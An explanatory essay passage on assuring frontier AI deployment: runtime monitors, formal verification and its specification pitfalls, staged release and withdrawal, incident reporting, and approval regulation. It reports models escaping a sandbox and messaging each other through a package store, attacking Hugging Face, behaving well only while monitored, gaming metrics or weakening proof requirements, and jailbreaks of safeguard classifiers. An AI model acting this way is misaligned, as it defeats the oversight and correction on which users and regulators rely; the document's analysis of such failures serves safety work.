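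Ammann describes a more flexible version with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. For example, an AI might run part of a power grid while the monitor checks each command and hands control to a simple verified program if a command threatens to push the voltage out of range. The developer has to prove that the monitor will always switch in time and that the backup can recover from any state in which it might take over, but doesn't need to understand the AI to prove either.

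But a guard protects only the channel it checks. If the model that controls the pump can also send messages, it could tell a nurse that the pump is broken and ask her to inject 10 milligrams by hand, and the proof about the pump would still be correct.

### Defining harm and modelling people

The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that the most important requirements are hard to define. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Harm depends on facts outside the program, and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs from its neural network. A measurable stand-in for harm may work well in ordinary use but fail once a capable AI optimises for it. For example, if the requirement is that no user reports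 being hurt, the AI can satisfy it by discouraging reports.

Proponents of provable safety argue that many useful requirements are narrow. A developer could build a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesiser that can't make certain pathogens. These are good uses of proof, but the synthesiser's specification still depends on a threat model. Someone has to list the pathogens, and the proof doesn't cover a dangerous one that is missing from the list.

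Another objection is that the world is too complicated to model, especially when it contains people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest conservative bounds. The world model allows for everything a person might do, rather than predicting what they will do, and the verifier checks that the system is safe in every case. This makes the guarantee more trustworthy but the system less useful. Suppose a self-driving car must never hit a pedestrian, and the world model allows one to step out two metres ahead at any moment. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared, with no reaction time, can stop within two metres only if it is going about 19 km/h or slower. To drive at normal speed, the car must rely on an assumption about how pedestrians behave, which some pedestrian will eventually violate.

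Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans against humanity would have to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But verifying safety demands more of a world model than an attack does, because the model has to be right about every plan rather than good enough for one. They acknowledge that a detailed and accurate model of human behaviour would amount to a generally intelligent AI, which would itself have to be verified.

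Proponents' better reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model, like a safety case, at least makes them explicit. But the social world is still hard to describe, so for now proof is much better suited to tasks involving doses, voltages and passwords than to advice, persuasion or research.

### Cheap proofs and difficult requirements

AI has largely removed the usual complaint about formal verification, which was that proofs took specialists years. In 2026, a team of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, a task that mathematicians had expected to take years. Anthropic reports that the proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. No human needs to read it, because a program called Lean checks every step. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the core of such a proof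 checker can be a few hundred lines of code.

Someone had to check that Claude had proved the right theorem. This was easy because Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line and mathematicians agree on what it means. A second program confirmed that the statement matched the one in Lean's standard library. A proof that a frontier model is safe could not be checked this way, because no library contains an agreed statement of that claim.

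AI systems are noticeably worse at translating intentions into formal statements than at proving those statements. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark in which researchers gave an AI tool the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 45.) The tool wrote the claim in Lean but specified that *x* was a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from a condition that is never met, so the false claim became provable and Lean's checker would have accepted the proof.

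Such errors are common. Tolmach and Klaus cite an AI agent that wrote formal statements of graduate-level mathematics. Of these statements, 89.5% passed the checker's basic tests, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another benchmark, AI-written descriptions of real software were almost always grammatical but matched the actual code only about 46% of the time. When asked to describe one particular program, Claude more or less reproduced a textbook description of the general method. Using other models as reviewers helps only partly, since in one case they missed a quarter of the faulty specifications. An AI rewarded for completing proofs also has an incentive to weaken the requirement until it is easy to prove.

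Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in the idea that experts are still needed. But Ammann, whose programme relies on AI-written proofs, also argues that as proofs scale up, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them.

Suppose verifying a system takes 100 days of expert work, 80 on the proof and 20 on the requirement and the models. If AI eliminates the expert work on the proof, the other 20 days remain. That is a fifth of the original time, and further progress in theorem proving cannot reduce it.

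AI can also help with those 20 days. It can suggest requirements, criticise them, and look for cases where two versions of a requirement give different answers. If an AI had shown the hospital that its pump could give 20 milligrams within a minute, the staff would have seen at once that the hourly limit was badly worded. This kind of help could be very valuable because people are often better at recognising a wrong result than at writing a complete rule. AI can't settle disagreements about questions such as how much risk is acceptable, which Ammann treats as a matter for public deliberation.

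The label "formally verified" also becomes less informative as proofs become easier to produce. Keles (2026) observes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that when proofs took years, researchers staked their reputations on them and other experts examined what had been proved. He guesses that AI may have multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by 1,000, and there are far too few experts to examine it all. He wants people to name the properties that have been proved instead of calling software formally verified.

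An approver could insist on a list of what the developers have proved and what they have merely assumed. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, made such a list when it audited the code behind one claim of mathematical proof. Some assumptions were standard, such as the correctness of Lean itself, while others were specific to the project, including one that the program's memory behaves consistently. An audit like this takes far less work than checking the proof by hand, and it shows the approver where problems are most likely to be.

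For frontier models, easily produced proofs are likely to be most useful for the ordinary software around the model, such as sandboxes, access controls and the switches that cut off a network connection. The requirements for this software are fairly easy to state. A proof that Artifactory never lets a user bypass its access rules might have kept OpenAI's models in their sandbox, if it covered the kind of flaw they exploited. But a proof could have stopped the models from exchanging messages through Artifactory only if someone had first specified that a package store must not carry messages between agents.

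## Release in stages, with monitoring and withdrawal

A proof can cover only the requirements that somebody has written down. To find out about the rest, a developer can release the model in stages, starting with a few users or uses, monitoring what happens, and expanding access at each stage only if the results from the last one are good.

Suppose the bank wants its model to answer letters. It starts with 500 volunteer customers, and a clerk reads every reply before it goes out. The bank counts complaints, wrong answers and replies that reveal another customer's details. It decides in advance to stop at the first such leak, and otherwise to expand the service after 10,000 letters if fewer than ten replies were seriously wrong. It also needs a way to withdraw the model. It can return the letters to clerks only while it still employs enough of them, so withdrawal becomes harder as the service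 grows.

A release stage also does little good if the developer watches the wrong thing, as OpenAI did when its trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o update mainly measured whether people liked the model.

### The comparison with drug trials

Medicines have gone through stages like these for decades. A new drug typically goes first to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, then to a few hundred patients, and then to up to a few thousand, usually alongside a comparison group that gets a placebo or an existing treatment. Doctors keep reporting side effects after approval because trials are too small to find the rare ones. A trial of 3,000 patients has a 74% chance of missing a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000.

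AI differs from medicine in ways that make the early stages of release less informative. A drug stays the same molecule from the first trial to the last, whereas an AI model can change within months. Anthropic went from Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 to Fable 5.2 in November. A drug's side effects mostly harm the patient who took it, but a model can harm people who have never used it. Trial patients have the disease the drug is meant to treat, so they resemble later patients. But the first users of a dangerous AI model are usually people the developer trusts, and their good behaviour is poor evidence of what criminals will do at the next stage.

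### What wider use reveals

Wider use can expose a route to harm that nobody listed, because users bring situations that the developer never imagined. Suppose a harm arises once in a million conversations. The chance that it stays out of sight in 100,000 test conversations is:

**(1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90**

In ten million real conversations, the same harm would occur about ten times, and the chance of it never occurring is about 1 in 22,000.

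Somebody must also recognise the harm and report it. If that happens in one case out of ten, ten million conversations produce one report on average, and there is a 37% chance of no report. On average, ten people suffer the harm before the developer hears of it, however rare the harm is. If the developer learned of half the cases, the average would be two.

Staging mostly limits the harm done after that first report. If the developer needs five days to investigate and stop the model, another 50 people will be harmed in that time at ten million conversations a day. At 100,000 a day, the expected number is 0.5. But with so few conversations, the first report takes 100 days to arrive on average, and a 30-day stage would produce one only about a quarter of the time. A stage small enough to be safe may therefore end before it reveals much, unless the developer extends it or gets better at noticing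 harm.

### One model with two levels of access

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to some cyber defenders and providers of critical software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. It said it hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. On 9 June it released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with its cyber safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

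The safeguards included classifiers that flagged requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. A less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged requests instead. Anthropic set the classifiers broadly enough that they also caught many harmless requests, but they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Anthropic's case for widening access rested mainly on tests of these safeguards. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. By the rule of three, this supports an upper bound of about one success per 330 hours of similar effort. A group of 100 attackers could put in that many hours in an afternoon. The UK's AISI had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. Anthropic thought it was probably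 impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, so it aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them widely. To do this, it began keeping all conversations with these models for 30 days.

The first withdrawal came three days after release. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit the flaw. The US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone. A script that the programmer Willison (2026) used to test his access every minute recorded a normal reply at 6:57 p.m. Pacific time and a failure at 6:59.

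Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that much weaker models could find the same flaws and produce the same demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the danger, but if it is right, the public lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days over a capability that weaker models already had. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the settlement a "fragile truce".

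There had been no agreed condition for stopping. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since started to draft one. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. A government and a developer could still disagree about the scores, but they would be able to identify which criteria they disagreed on.

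Anthropic still offers two versions of the same underlying model, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.2, while organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes. This arrangement's safety depends on the classifiers around Fable and the vetting of Mythos users, but a vetted organisation can still have a dishonest employee or a stolen password. Monitoring also has a gap. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that some business customers may have the company keep none of their data until it finishes a system that will do the monitoring on the customer's own computers.

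OpenAI has used similar arrangements. Besides restricting the first release of GPT-5.6, it has a separate cyber version of GPT-6. In 2019, it released its GPT-2 language model in four steps over nine months, from the smallest version to the largest, while looking for signs of misuse.

### Waymo and the freeways

Robotaxis have a much longer record of gaining permission in stages. Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project in 2009 and opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Before it expands, it tests on closed courses and then in phases on public roads.

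Waymo has published an analysis of 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same cities. The human figure includes a correction for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers are thought not to report. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

The analysis is the company's own, though it uses public crash reports so that others can repeat it. An independent study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), supports the general conclusion. It looked at about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would typically report to the police. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that driverless cars often travel empty,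 which lowers the injury rate because fewer people are aboard.

Neither study compared driving on freeways, where Waymo lost its permission. In May 2026 its cars drove into active construction zones, which led to restrictions and corrective measures. In November three cars entered a closed construction area on Highway 101 near San Francisco, and another seemed to try to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways starting 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the department's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety" and reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, and that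 this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted its freeway rides in California.

A good record in one setting did not show that the cars were ready for another. For the same reason, giving a chat model the ability to run code or move money should count as a new stage, even if the model has not changed. The DMV also acted early. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that the Highway 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions. An AI approver could likewise restrict an agent that tries to leave its sandbox, even if the attempt fails. The DMV could also withdraw permission for freeways alone, so it did not have to choose between tolerating the danger and shutting down the whole service.

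Other parts of the case apply less well to advanced AI. Regulators can compare cars with human drivers mile by mile, but nobody has an equivalent unit for a model that writes software, gives medical advice and drafts contracts. A car's operating conditions and potential harm are also more limited, because roads come in a few types and a car can only hit what is near it. Even Waymo's record provides little evidence about the worst outcomes. US traffic kills a little over one person per 100 million miles, so average driving would cause only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered, too few for a precise comparison.

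### What an incident report has to record

Crash reporting for driverless cars is more developed than incident reporting for AI models, but it still has large gaps. US rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily and its competitors do not, so IIHS could not calculate the competitors' crash rates. IIHS researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate records, and then judged that only 22% of 736 crashes were serious enough for an ordinary driver to report to the police. By contrast, about half of human drivers' crashes go unreported. IIHS concluded that the current system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

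Reports about AI models are probably much less complete. A driver usually knows when there has been a crash, but two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed. Nobody can say what share of such incidents goes unreported, because nobody knows the total. A developer can estimate how much its own monitoring misses by planting harmless imitations of dangerous conversations and counting how many the monitoring catches.

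To correct a threat model, a report needs more than a description of the harm:

| What to record | What it helps to correct |
|---|---|
| How much use there was, by type of task | The estimated rate of each harm |
| The versions of the model and safeguards, and the tools it could reach | Which systems the danger applies to |
| Each step, including any that failed | The chain of steps and their probabilities |
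| Who noticed, how, and how long it took | The assumed chance that monitoring works |
| Whether the threat model listed the route, and whether anyone had tested it | Whether to add a route, a test or a safeguard |

The number of failures has to be compared with the amount of use, which is easy to forget. Suppose a threat model assumes that a filter misses one dangerous request in 1,000, and reports then show 12 misses. The miss rate is six times the assumed rate if users made 2,000 dangerous requests, but lower than assumed if they made 20,000.

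The reports should also include near misses. These are more common than disasters, so they give the developer more to learn from, and they may show which of several safeguards is preventing most of the harm.

### Harms that staging may miss

The most serious objection to staged release is that a developer may discover some failures only by causing a disaster. A disaster that happens once in a billion conversations has only a 1% chance of appearing in a stage of ten million, so a clean stage is almost no evidence against it. Supporters can reply that disasters often have warning signs, as when Waymo's cars entered construction zones without hitting anyone, and this is a good reply for harms that build up through visible steps. But a patient attacker can spread suspicious requests over several accounts and more than 30 days, and a model that can detect monitoring may behave well until the monitoring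 stops. For these dangers, an approver needs a convincing safety case before the first stage. It can also keep the dangerous abilities at a limited stage permanently, as Anthropic has done so far with Mythos.

A developer cannot withdraw a model once its weights have been published or stolen. Anyone who has the weights can copy them, run them without supervision and train the safeguards away. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, was one of the models that matched Fable 5 on the flaws in Amazon's report. The US government could have Fable 5 switched off within hours, but it could do nothing about copies of Kimi K2.7 already on people's computers.

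A developer can still stage the release by running the model on its own servers for some months before publishing the weights. That would reveal many ordinary failures, but not what people could do after retraining the model, so the developer would have to retrain it for dangerous tasks itself and show that the result was still acceptable. Publishing weights lets outside researchers study a model closely and protects users from sudden withdrawals like that of Fable 5. But publication can't be reversed, so it calls for stronger evidence than opening a hosted service.

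Slow or diffuse harm is also hard to detect, because no single case looks like an incident. The drug company Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after approval, when a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Heart attacks are common, so a doctor could not tell from one patient whether the drug was to blame. If a chatbot made some users slightly more isolated or less able to work without it, the harm would be just as hard to detect from individual reports.

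If the developer chooses at random who gets access first, a staged release can help show whether the model causes harm, because those still waiting form a comparison group. Suppose 2% of people develop some problem in a given month, and the model raises this to 2.2%. The developer would need about 80,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Large AI companies have enough users for this, but the comparison ends when everyone gets access. A comparison lasting a few weeks would also miss harm that takes years to develop.

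A staged release that begins with the first customer does not cover harm from internal use, such as the Hugging Face intrusion. Developers can fix this by counting the first internal run as the first stage and giving the model few tools and no open internet connection. These limits slow research and may hide abilities that evaluators want to measure. Evaluators could restore the tools one at a time, under the same stopping conditions as a public release.

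Another objection to staged release is that it uses people as test subjects, which raises ethical concerns. Patients in a drug trial give consent, and in many large trials an independent committee watches the results and can recommend stopping. Most people who open a chatbot have agreed to nothing comparable, and the construction workers on Highway 101 had no say. Defenders of staging answer that every release exposes people to unknown risks, and that releasing a model to everyone at once exposes more people. This justifies small stages over large ones, but it doesn't justify leaving people uninformed. A developer could ask for volunteers, tell them what it is still unsure about, and compensate anyone the model harms, including people who never used it. It could also let an independent committee decide when to widen access. Anthropic itself judged that Fable 5's safeguards were robust enough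 for general release, while also wanting to release the model as soon as it could.

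## Approval by a government regulator

Under approval regulation, a company may not sell a product until a government agency accepts evidence that it is safe. This differs from a staged release, where the developer usually decides when to widen access. Governments already regulate new medicines and aircraft this way, by requiring approval before sale. Many people have proposed the same for frontier AI, including some who would have to apply for approval. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that his company supported licensing requirements with risk assessments before deployment.

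### How regulators approve medicines and aircraft

In 1937 an American company began selling a liquid form of a common drug for infections. It had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. The liquid contained a chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) describes how Congress in 1938 made companies give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and in 1962 also made them show that the drug works.

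The FDA judges a drug mainly by what happens to the people who take it in trials, which gives some protection against dangers that nobody has listed. Suppose 1,500 patients in a trial take a new drug, another 1,500 take a placebo, and the drug damages the hearing of one patient in 50. About 30 of the patients who take the drug will lose some hearing, and doctors can notice the difference between the groups even if no one had considered hearing loss a risk.

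Trials can miss harms that are rare or slow, or that fall on someone other than the patient. The sedative thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 unborn children worldwide. Salvador counts 17 in the United States, where the number was low because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve the drug. She refused because the company's evidence of safety was too weak, not because she had predicted the birth defects. An approver who can refuse for lack of evidence can therefore stop a danger that nobody's threat model includes. This is probably the best argument for approval regulation.

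Aircraft certification works from a list. The manufacturer and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agree on the requirements that a new design must meet and on how to show that it meets each one. Most come from a standing code with thousands of detailed conditions. For example, emergency lights must stay bright enough for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing, and a flight attendant must have a way into the cockpit in case the pilots pass out. If a design has unusual features, the FAA adds special conditions, of which the giant Airbus A380 had 32. Salvador reports that US commercial aviation had only two deaths from 2010 to 2024, with over ten million flights a year. (In January 2025 a collision between an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington killed 67 people.)

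The FAA's list of requirements works well because engineers understand flight and decades of crash investigations have led to new requirements. An AI regulator would have neither advantage, but it would still need a list, because trials are poor at detecting rare disasters that mostly hurt people outside the trial.

### A scheme for certifying frontier models

Salvador adapts aircraft certification to AI, with an imaginary regulator called the Federal AI Administration. The process has five phases, and the developer needs the regulator's agreement to move from one to the next:

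1. The developer reports how much computation it plans to use to train a model. Anything above 10²⁶ operations needs a certificate, a limit that no existing model had reached in 2024.
2. The developer applies for permission to train. It describes the model, the training timetable, the safety measures and the security of the data centres. It also predicts how capable the model will be at several checkpoints, which are saved versions from partway through training. A board of officials and independent experts checks all this.
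3. During training, the developer tests each checkpoint against its predictions, and the board can pause the work if the model turns out far more capable than expected. Meanwhile the two sides agree on a certification basis, which is the list of requirements for release, and on a plan for testing each one.
4. The developer runs the tests and argues that the results meet every requirement, much as in a safety case. The regulator has full access to the model and repeats a sample of the tests, ideally without telling the developer in advance which ones.
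5. The regulator issues a card that states where and how the developer may deploy the model. Any other deployment is illegal. The developer must then report incidents, admit inspectors and retest the model as new tools make it more capable, and the regulator can suspend the certificate.

The predictions in the second phase give a developer a financial reason to find out what its model will be able to do. If it overestimates the model's abilities, it pays for security it doesn't need, and if it underestimates them, it may have to pause an expensive training run partway through.

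The third phase lets the regulator respond to what training reveals. Suppose the checkpoints show that a model will be able to browse the web by itself. The regulator could add a special condition requiring the model to obey the files that websites use to keep automated visitors off certain pages, and the developer would have to design a test for that. If the finished model failed, the developer could retrain it and repeat many of the other tests, or seek approval for a narrower use.

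Starting the approval process before training also lets the regulator oversee internal use. If OpenAI's research model had been above the limit, the company would have needed approval for its safety measures long before the model attacked Hugging Face. An inspector could have asked what the sandbox was connected to, but perhaps would not have asked whether models could send each other messages through a package store. A company could still copy a model after training and use it secretly in its own offices. Salvador rates this as one of the hardest violations to detect and recommends protecting employees who report it.

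The limit on computation will probably become less effective over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from smaller models. Salvador points out that the best model of 2021 had 280 billion weights, and that a model with 7 billion outperformed it by late 2023. Keeping the limit fixed would let a growing number of dangerous models through, but lowering it would require many more developers to seek approval and overload the regulator.

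### Where the list of requirements runs out

When the regulator agrees to the certification basis, it accepts that a model meeting every item is ready for release. Dangers missing from the list are not tested for. Salvador suggests using threat modelling to draw up the list, and thinks the difficulty of making it comprehensive may be "the most threatening of all challenges" to the approval of AI.

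This is the completeness problem again, and Salvador gives three reasons why it is worse for AI than for aircraft. People have only a few years' experience of frontier models, so regulators will miss dangers that nobody has encountered yet. Regulators also tend to assume that future harms will be no worse than past ones. Finally, a model might meet every requirement and still cause a disaster when several small weaknesses interact.

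Salvador proposes lengthening the list through public comment, consultation between agencies and studies of new risks. Public comment exposed loopholes in the 2022 US export controls on computer chips, and the government drew on the comments when it revised the rules a year later. But although commenters can point out gaps in a list, they cannot show that it is complete.

Requirements, like the entries in a threat model, can be too broad to test. But a requirement with a definite test, such as a score below 20% on a set of hacking puzzles, covers little beyond what that test measures. Salvador expects early lists of requirements to lean towards broad principles and warns that very specific requirements can give an illusion of safety.

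Long lists also have a statistical problem. Suppose a model meets all 200 requirements, but each test has a 1% chance of failing it by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the model passes everything is:

**0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13**

The regulator would have to allow retests, or it would turn away most of the models that deserve a certificate. But if the test catches a violation 90% of the time, a model that breaks one of the requirements has a 27% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The regulator can reduce this problem by counting all the attempts together instead of accepting the best one.

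### The case against copying the FDA

In their 2024 paper *An FDA for AI?*, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist known for his work on the FDA, and Carson Ezell argue that simply copying FDA-style approval regulation would suit frontier AI badly. They do not reject approval regulation itself.

One difficulty is deciding what to measure. Researchers running a cancer trial can count how many patients are alive after five years, but no one has agreed on an equivalent for a model that drafts contracts and writes software. Carpenter and Ezell observe that approval regulation belongs to a "world of large samples and well-defined risks". It is also unclear what the product is, because the same model weights can behave very differently when connected to new tools, and several companies may share the work of training, adapting and selling a model. Harm from AI can also spread from one system to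 another.

Salvador proposes that regulators follow the FAA, which needs no single measure of success, and approve a model only for stated conditions of use. This addresses the vague definition of the product, but it is less helpful in deciding what to measure, because each requirement still needs a test that predicts harm.

Companies may also cheat. Volkswagen fitted 11 million cars with software that reduced their emissions only during laboratory tests. Boeing persuaded the FAA to waive a requirement about cockpit alerts on its 737 MAX and hid what it knew about one of the aircraft's systems. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator could also be misled without anyone at the company intending it, because a model can recognise a test and behave better during it.

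Carpenter and Ezell themselves partly answer this objection by noting that drug companies make most of their money from new products, so they need to keep the regulator's trust. The same should be true of AI developers, whose models go out of date within months. Salvador suggests that Boeing may have been more willing to cheat because it needs new approvals less often. But the incentive to keep the regulator's trust would be weakest when it mattered most, because a company that believed its next model would put it permanently ahead of its rivals would care little about later approvals.

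Another worry is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is meant to control. Companies pay part of the FDA's budget through fees, and the FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. An AI regulator would depend on the industry even more, because developers employ many of the people who understand frontier models. Secret tests, published reasons for each decision and protection for whistleblowers would help. At Volkswagen, an employee disobeyed his supervisors and finally told regulators about the device the company used to cheat emissions tests.

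A certificate can also create false confidence. Users who think the government has declared a model safe may check its work less carefully, and its developer may stop looking for dangers outside the agreed list. The regulator can limit this by stating on the certificate which dangers it covers, though few users are likely to read that statement.

Approval also takes time. Clinical trials can last a decade, while training a frontier model takes several months. Salvador would save time by having the developer and regulator agree on requirements during training, but still lists the effect on American leadership in AI among the problems that need much more work.

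### What the US government can block

China comes closest to approval regulation for AI. Since 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register with regulators before offering a chatbot to the public, although the assessment mostly covers forbidden content. The United States has a voluntary review that developers may find hard to decline.

President Trump set up this review on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Officials measure models' hacking abilities with classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose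 those partners.

The review selects models only by their cyber ability, so it would miss a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens. Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass them, but prevents outsiders from judging whether the tests measure the right things. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also notes that major developers might decline to take part, that 30 days might be too short to find the risks, and that the sensitive details the government collects could attract attackers.

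The review soon looked less voluntary. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become the norm. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported in July that the administration had begun to decide which organisations got early access to new models, a choice developers had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases.

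The detailed rules for the review were ready by early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but the government has not published them. Conner pointed out in October that outsiders therefore do not know which models the rules cover, who may read them, or whether they stop developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

The order itself gives no power to block a release. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But section 5 leaves federal agencies' existing legal powers unchanged, including export control. US export law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so export controls can affect users in the United States.

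The Congressional Research Service describes the June action as "requiring Anthropic to suspend access" to a model, while Brennan Center (2026) describes it as a ban on access by foreigners. Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not check users' nationality, so a developer able to check might have kept serving Americans. The government therefore has no general power to refuse approval for a model, though it can sometimes stop a release by other means.

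The courts would have to decide how far those means extend. The online law journal Just Security argued in June that judges would quickly stop any licensing requirement without a basis in statute. Export controls rest on a statute, but Congress did not write it to license AI models, and the Supreme Court expects clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic importance. A new licensing law would also face free-speech challenges, although courts have accepted some licensing before publication when the process is quick and a judge can review the result.

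In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, but objects to doing so under secret rules. A president could delay one company's model and approve a competitor's, or give one political party early access before an election, and the public might never know. Conner wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional veto. The Center for American Progress is a critic of the administration, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also concluded that the order had created a preapproval system that was not really voluntary.

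The arrangements were still changing in the autumn. In October a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report security incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on 3 December the task force's chairs and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of an accord between them. One goal was for developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Because the accord is nonbinding, it is unclear what would happen to a developer that missed a deadline.

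### Europe, California and Britain

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Salvador's limit, has it. Developers must assess and reduce these risks, and can show that they do so by following a Code of Practice that independent experts finished in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

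The code always requires the developer to consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people on a large scale. The developer must also look for other dangers, and some of its testing must be open-ended so that it can find unexpected behaviour. For each risk, the developer builds a risk model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, and compares the result with limits it has set. The code requires a safety margin in case the estimates are wrong or the safeguards fail.

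The developer then sends the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, a report with its reasons for releasing the model. The report must include the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, which usefully gives the office something definite to watch for. But the developer normally has to send the report only by the time of release, and does not have to wait for the office to agree.

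Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but did not propose changing the timetable for frontier models.

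Salvador argues that any regulator that can force recalls is "an approval regulator in all but name", because it effectively controls what companies dare to release. This is partly true of the Commission, since a developer that expected a recall would probably ask for the Commission's view before release. But the Commission must find something wrong before it can order a recall, which takes time, and a recall does little once people have downloaded a model's weights.

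California relies more on disclosure. Its law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, but it cannot block a release. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

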